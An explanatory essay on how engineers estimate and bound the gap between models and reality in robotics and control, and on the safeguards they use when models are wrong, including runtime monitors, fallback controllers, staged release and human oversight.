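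| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The savings are measured against getting an equally precise answer from real trials alone. For the tomato policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, a useful but modest improvement. The 60 paired results also required more than 60 real attempts, because each result for this policy averaged five attempts with the same object.

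The last two rows use the same robot, policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation, which accounted for most of the agreement between the two. With that position excluded, the simulator could not predict which objects would cause trouble. A simulator can therefore achieve a good correlation just by distinguishing easy cases from hard ones, which an engineer might have been able to do without it.

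Extra simulations reduce uncertainty about the average simulated score, but not about the correction, which depends on the real trials. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations of π0 by reusing objects, but their main method stopped improving after about 5,000. The method improves on real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

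The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the real and simulated scenes are random samples from the same population. This experiment met that condition only approximately. Nobody has a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so the researchers took the extra simulated objects from a separate collection and removed kinds unlike their real objects.

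*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies a similar method to delicate manipulation. It builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. It calculates separate intervals for the simulator's average and the correction, then adds them. A more faithful copy of the scene should bring simulated scores closer to real ones, but photographs do not record friction or weight.

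### Smith's objection to simulation

Smith's objection that a simulation is itself built from a model applies to simulation used alone, but not to paired trials, because everything in the world can affect the real trial in each pair. Suppose damp bottles slip out of a robot's grip and the simulator doesn't model dampness. The robot's real scores with damp bottles will be lower than its simulated ones, and the correction will lower the estimate. The engineers can find out that the simulator is wrong without having thought of dampness, although they will still have to work out the cause.

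This works only for conditions that occur in the trials. If 1% of the bottles in a factory are damp, 60 random trials have a 55% chance of including none. If every bottle in the laboratory is dry, more trials there will not help. Even when the sample is representative, its average can obscure a rare problem, as Waymo's overall injury rate can. To rule out a rare failure, engineers need either far more trials or a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

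Smith thought that engineers could not learn from a missile system's real use, because the system might not survive a mistake. But engineers can test part of such a system safely. They can run a warning radar without launching missiles in response to its alarms. By Ray's dates, the moon set off the alarm at Thule four days after the station began initial operations. The alarm revealed an omission that engineers could not have found with a simulation that left out the moon. Those four days of operation could not show how the radar would perform in a mass missile attack, so the Air Force still had to rely on the model for that.

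## Can engineers put a limit on the remaining error?

An error bound is a limit on how far the world can depart from a model, together with the assumptions under which the limit holds. The simulation lemma gives one only if the model's error in every state already has a known limit. Engineers can assume such a limit and design a controller that tolerates errors within it. They can also calculate one by comparing the model with a more detailed model, or infer one from trials.

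### Designing for every system near the model

In robust control, an engineer designs a single controller for the model and every system within a stated distance of it. That distance is usually larger for faster signals. *Stability Robustness*, by Dahleh and Verghese, explains that a model is often accurate for slow changes but less accurate for fast ones, where small effects that the modeller left out begin to matter.

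Such effects are dangerous because a controller keeps reacting to what it measures. If the real system responds differently from the model, a correction can come at the wrong moment and increase the error, which leads to a bigger correction. A system in which errors grow like this is unstable. The small-gain condition rules it out. In the form that LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives for relative errors, it requires that

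|T(ω)| × |W(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

T(ω) measures how strongly the controlled model follows a target that oscillates at frequency ω. W(ω) is the largest relative difference allowed between the real system's response and the model's at that frequency. Their product is the most a discrepancy can be multiplied by each time it goes round the feedback loop. If the product is below 1, the discrepancy dies away.

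A robot arm's controller might set the arm's speed to ω_c times its distance from the target. With ω_c at 10 rad/s, an arm 10 cm from the target moves at 1 m/s. In the model, the motor responds instantly, although the real motor responds 0.1 seconds late. The model's closed-loop response is therefore ω_c/(s + ω_c), where s denotes a rate of change.

At frequency ω, the size of the response is ω_c/√(ω² + ω_c²). The delay shifts an oscillation by 0.1ω radians, so it causes a relative error of at most 0.1ω. Multiplying the response size by this error bound gives 0.1ω_c × ω/√(ω² + ω_c²), which is always less than 0.1ω_c. If ω_c is no more than 10 rad/s, the product stays below 1 and the arm is guaranteed to be stable.

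The true limit is (π/2) ÷ 0.1, or about 15.7 rad/s. At that setting the arm can swing back and forth once every 0.4 seconds, and the 0.1-second delay, a quarter of that cycle, is just enough to keep the swing going. At 20 rad/s, an arm that starts 10 cm from its target swings 15 cm past it, and each later swing is larger.

Most of the difference between 10 and 15.7 comes from rounding up the error. The error's exact size is 2|sin(0.05ω)|, which never exceeds 2, and using it raises the guaranteed limit to about 14.8 rad/s. The rest of the difference arises because the condition covers every error of that size, and LibreTexts notes that it ignores any special structure in the error, such as the fact that this one is a delay. Course slides from NASA add that the condition is exact for the family as a whole. If it fails, some system in the family is unstable, and the proof constructs such a system,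 which engineers can study in a more detailed simulation.

Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* lists the theorem's assumptions. The controller must stabilise the model, and the error must be stable and stay within the stated size. The theorem does not establish whether that size is correct. If the motor is really 0.2 seconds late, the true limit falls to 7.9 rad/s, and the arm with a "guaranteed" setting of 10 rad/s swings out of control. An engineer who allows for 0.2 seconds from the start gets a guarantee only up to 5 rad/s, and so a slower arm. A stable arm can also overshoot. Even with the expected delay, the arm set to 10 rad/s goes 5 cm past a target 10 cm away before it settles, so it would hit a wall 3 cm behind the target.

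### Adaptive controllers and the Rohrs example

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so its designer doesn't need exact numbers for the model. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers stay stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that all these proofs assume the designer knows the system's relative degree, roughly the number of successive lags between a command and its effect. But real systems always have extra lags at high frequencies.

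In the main example from Rohrs and colleagues, the model has a single lag of one second. The controller's command is a × target − g × output, and the correct settings are a = 1.5 and g = 1. They then added two lags that the model leaves out, each about 15 times as fast as the modelled one. These barely affect slow signals. A controller with fixed settings would be stable for any feedback gain g from zero up to about 17, so a gain of 1 has a large margin.

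The adaptive controller started with a gain of 0.65. These are the results of the simulations, where t is the time in seconds:

| Target | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3 | Unstable after a slow drift |

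The settings drift because the adjustment rule changes each one in proportion to the error multiplied by a measured signal. A disturbance makes the error and the signal rise and fall together, so their product doesn't average out to zero. The gain therefore keeps growing, even though no gain would remove the error. The output looks settled for minutes, until the gain is high enough for the extra lags to make the system unstable. At 16.1 rad/s the system fails faster, because the lags delay the response by half a cycle and each correction then strengthens the oscillation.

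A weaker disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long. An engineer who stopped the test early would conclude that the controller worked.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because their assumptions exclude a system with three lags. The dispute was about what it meant for practice. In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The published version is milder and accepts adaptive control where a backup controller known to be stable, or some other "safety net", can take over.

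The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher on adaptive control, who thought the explanation was incomplete. He attributed the problem to the constant target, which contains enough information to determine only one setting, while the controller was adjusting two. In the example, any pair with a = g + 0.5 makes the steady output equal the target. These pairs include 1.5 and 1, 10.5 and 10, and 20.5 and 20, the last of which is unstable. Disturbances can push the settings along this line. Åström's remedy is a target that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both settings. If the operator can't choose the target, the controller can add small test signals or follow his rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and stop adapting when the data are uninformative.

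Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a varied target helps, but warned that it isn't always enough. Some of the signals that destabilised their example were varied enough by the usual measure. The variation has to be at low frequencies and outweigh the disturbance.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) cites more than a dozen papers from 1979 to 1992 that modified the algorithms to withstand disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. One modification caps the gain. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that a cap keeps the errors bounded for a stated class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They set the cap at 16.7 and used the target that had caused the first failure in the table. The gain climbed for 23 simulated minutes until it reached the cap, then stayed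 there, and the output remained bounded. When they removed the cap, the system became unstable.

A bounded system can still perform poorly. With a constant target of 10, the capped system never settled and repeated the same cycle indefinitely. Hussain and colleagues also chose the cap of 16.7 using the exact values of the lags that the model was supposed to leave out. Rohrs and colleagues had tried a second set of fast dynamics, less damped than the first, for which any gain above about 4.4 is unstable. A cap of 16.7 would give no protection there, so the designer still needs a limit on what the model omits.

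### Measuring the gap at each state and action

A single limit for the whole model has to cover its largest errors, so it can be much too high where the model is accurate. For example, a model may predict a robot's motion well when it drives straight and badly when it turns. A gap function gives a separate limit for each state and action. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) calculates one for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Its model predicts the robot's next position and heading from its speed and turning rate. The paper compares this model with Gazebo, a detailed simulator in which the same command has slightly different results each time.

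1. They chose sample states so close together that every possible state lies within 0.017 of one, and 441 combinations of speed and turning rate.
2. For each state and action, they ran the simulator 1,000 times for a hundredth of a second, averaged the results, and compared the average with the model's prediction.
3. An optimisation program found the smallest function of a chosen form that was at least as large as the difference at every sample, plus a margin because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of the average.
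4. They added further margins to cover the states between the samples.
5. They used a design program to find a controller that would reach a target and avoid obstacles even if the model was wrong by as much as the gap function allowed.

The method assumes a limit on how quickly the gap changes between neighbouring samples and a limit on the simulator's random variation. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated both limits from data, and deliberately used a high figure for the variation. A sudden change between two samples, such as at the lip of a ramp, would break the first assumption.

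Their earlier method, introduced in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024), did not account for random variation in the simulator. When they ran a controller based on it 1,000 times in Gazebo from the same starting point, the robot collided with an obstacle 44 times. With the new gap function, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The newer paper gives its controller a guarantee of 95.95%, which is 100% minus the chances that the limit is wrong for the robot's two position coordinates (0.84% each) and its heading (2.37%).

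The guarantee is much narrower than the result. It covers only the robot's average path, which can be safe even when individual paths are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average path runs safely down the middle. The absence of collisions is therefore separate and in some ways better evidence, because it concerns individual runs. The proof also limits the chance of error for only one state and action at a time, while a ten-second journey passes through 1,000 such pairs. The experiment used no physical robot. The guarantee concerns the gap between a simple model and the Gazebo simulator, so it doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out.

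Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. The gap function allows a position error of about 0.112 m in each step, but the robot can travel only 0.01 m in that time. No controller could withstand such errors if they always pushed the robot towards an obstacle, so the paper must have used other numbers or a less demanding design step, and it omits the details. It also lists margins of 0.01 for the position estimates, which would give a guarantee of only about 57% under its own formula. A margin of 0.05 reproduces the published gap, so 0.01 is probably a misprint.

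The form of the function is another weak point, since a badly chosen form makes the limit needlessly large. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) instead uses a neural network, which can represent a function of almost any shape. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half for a robot described by only two coordinates. This study also compares a model with a simulator, and assumes the simulator has no random variation.

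In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap on real robots. They used a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can operate remotely. Their model treats each robot as a point that moves forwards and turns. They sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next position and heading were from the model's prediction. They used the largest difference they saw as the limit for every state and action. This single limit is less detailed than a gap function, but it is based on measurements of real robots.

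After 600 measurements on the wheeled robots, the researchers could state with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of future differences would be below the limit. A larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, they made 100 measurements, enough to support the same statement for at least 97% of future differences. They then added random errors up to the limit to their simulation and adjusted the controllers until they passed hundreds of simulated obstacle courses. The controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the real wheeled robots and all 10 on the real four-legged one.

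These guarantees apply to a single step. If errors were independent and each step had exactly a 99.5% chance of staying within the limit, only 37% of runs would stay within it for all 200 steps. Going over the limit once may not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer describes that run. The simulation also draws a new random error at each step, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel pulls to the same side every time.

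### What a run of successes proves

Akella and colleagues' 95% confidence comes from a formula that works for any kind of failure. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so Np ≈ 3 and

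p ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 trials with no failures, engineers can use what statisticians call the rule of three to put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such sets of trials would have no failures.

| Trials, all successful | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (four-legged robot) | 30% | 26% |
| 40 (wheeled robots) | 7.5% | 7.2% |
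| 1,000 (simulated TurtleBot) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The real runs by Akella and colleagues are thus weak evidence by themselves, since a four-legged robot that failed one run in five would still have an 11% chance of completing all ten. To put the limit at one failure in a million, the rule requires three million trials without a failure, and engineers have to start counting again if they change the controller.

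The rule needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, but the trials must be a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a delivery robot completes 1,000 test trips on dry pavement without a failure. If 5% of its trips in service are in the rain and it fails on a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, more than three times the limit the rule gives. If the engineers had picked 1,000 trips at random from real service, about 50 would have been in the rain, and the chance of seeing no failure would have been less than 1 in 23,000.

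Repeating one trip 1,000 times doesn't meet the condition either. The simulated TurtleBot started all 1,000 trips from the same point, so the 0.3% limit applies only to trips from that point in that simulator.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this kind of test into training. They trained neural networks in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. After each round of training, a program tested the network in randomly chosen scenarios. To pass, the network had to succeed 459 times in a row, which gives 99% confidence that it would fail in at most 1% of scenarios. If it failed, the program added the failed scenarios to the training set and restarted the test from zero. Once it passed, the program widened the range of starting states and repeated the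 process.

The range over which the final policies passed was 6 times as large as a standard mathematical proof could certify for the cart, and 224 times as large for the drone. The policies also worked on a real cart and a real drone, even with a powerful fan blowing on them. The controller with the mathematical proof failed on the drone when the fan was on, because the real drone differed too much from the simplified linear model used in the proof.

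The statistical guarantee didn't always hold outside the simulator used for the test either. Policies from the first round had passed the same test over a smaller range of starting states. One could not balance the pole on the real cart, and neither of the two drone policies could complete a course in Gazebo. The course may have taken the drone outside the range covered by its test, but a failure rate of at most 1% in one simulator was still a poor guide to performance in another.

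### Limits on individual predictions

Conformal prediction also relies on trials, but it puts a limit on the error of the next prediction instead of on a failure rate. The engineer collects N past errors and sorts them by size. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the sorted list. The chance that it will exceed every past error is therefore 1/(N + 1), for any model and any distribution of errors.

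In the Robotarium experiment with a real robot, Akella and colleagues used the largest of their 600 measured errors as a limit. By the conformal argument, the next error has a 600 in 601 chance of being no larger. An engineer content with 95% could use the 571st smallest error instead, since 571/601 is just over 95%. The robot would then add at least that distance to the clearance its model recommends around an obstacle. The smaller limit lets the robot pass through narrower gaps, but about one prediction in 20 will be wrong by more than the limit.

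The 95% is an average over all the conditions in the sample. If a tenth of the robot's moves are on carpet and all the large errors happen there, the limit fails for half of the moves on carpet. The argument also depends on the next error coming from the same conditions as the measured ones, and the robot's own behaviour can change those conditions. If the robot relies on the new limit to drive through narrower gaps, it may turn more sharply than it did when the engineer measured the errors. The old errors then no longer support the limit, although a monitor that compares predictions with results may detect the change.

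## What limits the harm when the model is wrong?

An error bound fails if the assumptions behind it are false, and many systems have no error bound. Engineers therefore add safeguards that can work even when the main model is wrong. A safeguard might measure the result of each action and correct it, block certain actions, hand control to a simpler program, or keep a new system away from most people at first. Each safeguard also relies on assumptions, but usually far fewer than the main model does.

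### What feedback can correct

Suppose a heating program calculates a room's heat loss as 100 watts for every degree the room is warmer than the air outside. It is 0°C outside and the target is 20°C, so the program sets the heater to 2,000 W. But a window is ajar, so the room loses 125 W per degree and settles at 2,000 ÷ 125 = 16°C.

Feedback would correct this. Once an hour, the program could compare the thermometer reading with the target and add 100 W for every degree of shortfall. The table shows the results for an accurate thermometer and for one that hangs above a lamp and reads 2°C too high, assuming that the room settles within the hour.

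| Hour | Power, accurate thermometer | Room temperature | Power, faulty thermometer | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 W | 16.0°C | 2,000 W | 16.0°C |
| 2 | 2,400 W | 19.2°C | 2,200 W | 17.6°C |
| 3 | 2,480 W | 19.8°C | 2,240 W | 17.9°C |
| Eventually | 2,500 W | 20.0°C | 2,250 W | 18.0°C |

Feedback makes the system depend less on its model and more on its sensor. With the accurate thermometer, the room reaches 20°C even though the program has the wrong figure for heat loss and no information about the window. The program keeps adding corrections until the reading matches the target, so it cancels any error that the heater is powerful enough to make up for. With the faulty thermometer, it stops adding corrections when the reading is 20°C, although the room is at 18°C. A program with the right figure for heat loss and no thermometer would have done better.

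Feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared, so an insulin pump that doses only after glucose rises always responds late to a meal. Feedback also corrects only what the sensor measures. If a gas heater's flue is blocked, a program that measures only room temperature will keep heating the room while carbon monoxide builds up.

### Limits on the action itself

A traffic signal's cabinet contains a controller, which times the lights, and a separate conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit. The monitor has no model of traffic and mainly checks for lights that must never be green together. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* (Gordon and Tighe, 2005), it can also check for clearance times that are missing or too short, abnormal voltages, and the loss of the signal that shows the controller is still running.

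If a check fails, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the traffic lights flash red in every direction, which drivers should treat as an all-way stop. The American rules in *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* require an independent flasher, so the flashing doesn't depend on the controller that has failed. The flashing continues until a technician fixes the problem, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021).

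The county adds that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn a signal head so that the wrong drivers can see its lights. The monitor would not detect this, because it checks the electricity going to the lamps, not the direction they face.

Insulin pumps have a similar safeguard. The user or a doctor sets a maximum dose, and the pump will not deliver more than that at one time, whatever the program calculates. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and she needs 6 units for a large meal, so her maximum must be at least 6. If it is set at 6 and a fault makes the program calculate a dose of 30 units when she hasn't eaten, the pump delivers only 6, but that could still lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL. The cap may make a fatal error treatable, but a cap low enough to prevent all harm would be too low to cover her normal meals.

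Many pumps also suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling fast. This safeguard is weaker than the cap because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and the decision to suspend usually depends on the same sensor as the dose. If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin and then fails to stop. The cap still works in that case because it doesn't use the sensor.

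### Handing over to a simpler controller

Operating limits confine a system to conditions in which engineers have tested it. A driverless taxi service may cover only certain streets and types of weather. In California, a regulator imposed such a limit by banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The ban prevents collisions in freeway work zones without requiring a software repair. A car that has to enforce a limit itself must be able to detect when it has reached it, so a rule against entering work zones doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the cones.

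In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller normally runs the system. This controller may be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A monitor watches it and, when necessary, hands control to a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can then update the complex controller without repeating the whole safety analysis.

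The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to look at least one step ahead so that it switches while the state is still recoverable.

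For example, the warehouse robot's model predicts that the robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.1 m between checks. The monitor can therefore safely wait for the next check if the obstacle is at least 0.6 m away, but must brake immediately if it is closer.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back, or the two controllers might alternate rapidly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Its monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into a single index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. The simple controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index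 falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, and the simple controller took over and restored its balance.

The complex controller can also be a person. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that continually calculates where the aircraft would go if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground on a terrain map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

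### How well monitors detect failure

Engineers know the equations for the F-16 and the pendulum well, but nobody has an equation for the states from which a robot arm can still put a bowl on a plate. Researchers therefore build monitors to look for signs of trouble. Checking motors and sensors is not enough, because a robot in perfect working order can still pick up the wrong cup, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

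Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on such alarms helps. They ran two general-purpose robot models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks and saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals, so that they could return to any saved moment and see how the attempt would have ended if the robot had continued or tried to recover. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time. They adjusted it to give false alarms in about 5% of successful attempts, then tested it on new attempts.

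| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail without a monitor | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures the monitor missed | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| Successful attempts with a false alarm | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| False-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even | 1.01% | 0.45% |

The break-even rate is so low because a false alarm wastes much more effort than a correct one saves. The researchers measured effort in resets, where one reset is the work of setting up the scene again, and counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, the average correct alarm came at step 133 of 220, so stopping then saved only 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, because someone had to set up the scene again and the robot had to repeat work that was going well. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 failures and save 11 resets, but its 63 false alarms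 would waste 78.

Such a monitor could still be useful for safety. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, which harms nobody. The same monitor would be worth using if each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to a little over half a reset, and a spilled pan of hot oil would easily do that much damage.

The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot does next. Of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, 14 included a moment from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it continued. That number rose to 33 when the robot instead used a fixed recovery routine (freeze, put down anything it was holding, draw back and try again). Using this routine instead of a reset reduced the losses from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests. A monitor based on the robot model's internal activity reduced losses in three of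 six tests with a weakened robot that failed more often.

Monitors can also be less reliable on new tasks. The researchers set the monitor that reads internal activity to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate was 26.5% on tasks it had not seen. An alarm from this kind of monitor can at least help engineers find the cause of a failure. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the robot model located the bowl incorrectly or issued the command to close too early. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish the two because it reports which internal features contributed most to the alarm.

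Several monitors catch more kinds of failure than one, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that they can also add false alarms. If two monitors each independently give a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts, nearly 10% of those attempts will have at least one false alarm.

### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for software written by AI agents, in a sequence companies already use for other software. A hospital could introduce a new insulin-dosing program in the same way.

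A hospital testing a dosing program would first replay old patient records through it, which can reveal crashes and absurd doses. The hospital would then run the program in shadow, where it calculates doses from live data but doctors still decide what patients get. This can reveal late laboratory results, a ward that records glucose in different units, or patients for whom the program and the doctors disagree. It cannot show what the program's doses would do, because nobody receives them. A traffic controller run in shadow has the same limitation, since it can log the green light it would have chosen but not the queue that would have followed.

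A small trial is the first stage that can reveal the effects of the program's actions. The hospital should decide in advance when to stop the trial. Suppose it expects 1% of patients to have a severe episode of low glucose, and plans to stop if 5 or more of the first 100 do. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 1 in 300. If it is 8%, the trial will stop 91% of the time. But if the program triples the rate to 3%, the trial will continue 82% of the time. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear.

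Some faults appear only at scale, so no small trial can reveal them. Ten Waymo cars would not have produced the backlog of help requests that built up during the San Francisco power cut. A trial also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the results. Most people in Robodebt's pilots never contacted the department, but the government expanded the scheme anyway.

After the trial, the hospital would add wards gradually and keep the old system ready as a backup. Manufacturers can recall a device or withdraw a software update, as Tandem did with its phone app. But a recall starts only after someone has connected an injury with the device, and it can't undo doses patients have already received.

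### Fallbacks that cause harm

A fallback is also an action based on a model. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a maneuver meant to make it safer. A pump that suspends insulin because of a falsely low glucose reading can cause ketoacidosis. FDOT's *Chapter 3 Signals* allows a conflict monitor to switch signals to flashing red at any time, so a driver approaching a green light in Florida may have little warning.

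An error in the main model can carry over into the switching rule, as it does in the warehouse robot. The robot's monitor applies the brakes somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 m from an obstacle. In tests with a normal load, the robot needed an average of 0.56 m to stop, not the predicted 0.5 m. If it always needed 0.56 m, it would hit the obstacle in about 60% of emergencies, even though the monitor and brakes worked as designed. Braking 20 cm earlier would prevent nearly all of these collisions but cause more unnecessary stops.

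Nesti and colleagues faced the same trade-off with a rover that uses laser distance readings to slow down or stop near obstacles. They kept the safety zones at its sides small because larger ones would have stopped it repeatedly in a two-metre-wide corridor. For the pendulum, they varied the model's parameters by 5% and looked for states that the monitor wrongly treated as recoverable. They found none, but acknowledge that such a search gives no absolute guarantee.

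The designers of the F-16 system dealt with this by restricting the fallback. They required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low an airspeed, or after equipment it depends on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

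### Monitors that miss the same things

A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same cases as the system it checks. Suppose a controller misses 10% of obstacles and so does its monitor. If their errors are independent, only 1% of obstacles will get past both, but if they share a camera that cannot detect glass doors, both will miss every glass door.

*GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants with digital controls, the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults present in every identical copy. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about monitors that AI agents write from the same documents as the program, because anything missing from the documents may be missing from both the monitor and the program.

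The usual remedy is to make the monitor different from the model it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, and Krentsel and colleagues recommend independent measurements. The rover's monitor uses only the laser, so a misleading camera image cannot affect it. Nesti and colleagues also run the monitor and the neural network on separate operating systems. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If everything shares one operating system, a crash can stop the monitor and the simple controller too.

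Even when people design two parts separately, it is hard to guarantee that the parts will fail in different cases. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program from the same specification, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain. Separate teams can struggle with the same part of a problem or overlook the same thing.

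### People as the fallback

Designers often rely on a person to step in when everything else fails. In the F-16 incident, the student's instructor was watching from another aircraft, understood the danger and radioed three times for the student to recover. The student was unconscious, so the calls made no difference. The third call came at about the moment the automatic system acted.

A human supervisor may not be paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and they get less practice at taking over as the machine improves.

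Supervisors can also lack information. By the time Cruise's remote staff connected to the car, it was already moving with the pedestrian underneath. At Thule, by contrast, the people assessing the alarm had time to think. According to Smith, they also knew things the radar could not detect, such as where Khrushchev was.

People also decide whether to leave a safeguard switched on. Hobbs and colleagues quote research in which one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the F-16 system off. To find out what pilots would accept, engineers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers then designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

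In many designs now, a machine takes the urgent action and a person decides whether to restart. When someone throws a box in front of one rover, its monitor sends a stop command within a tenth of a second, and the neural network cannot take control again until an operator allows it.

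## Can anyone prove that nothing important was left out?

Engineers add monitors, fallbacks and staged releases because a model may have left out something important. They would need fewer if they could prove that it hadn't. Smith objected in 1985 that a correctness proof shows only that a program meets its specification. But an engineer can also write down what a system assumes about the world, and prove that it will do what people want if those assumptions are true. A group of prominent AI researchers now wants to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs of this kind, and their critics raise much the same objection as Smith.

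### Assumptions, specification and requirement

The logic of such proofs owes most to two software engineering researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it together in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The environment assertion, E, is what is true of the world whatever the computer does.
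- The specification, S, is how the computer must behave where it meets the world, at its sensors and switches.

The engineer then has to show that

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no other knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor in the shaft. S requires it to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. According to E, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Together, S and E imply that the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. But if a full car rises only 6 more inches, it stops 2.25 inches below the floor and somebody trips, even though the computer has met its specification and the proof contains no mistake.

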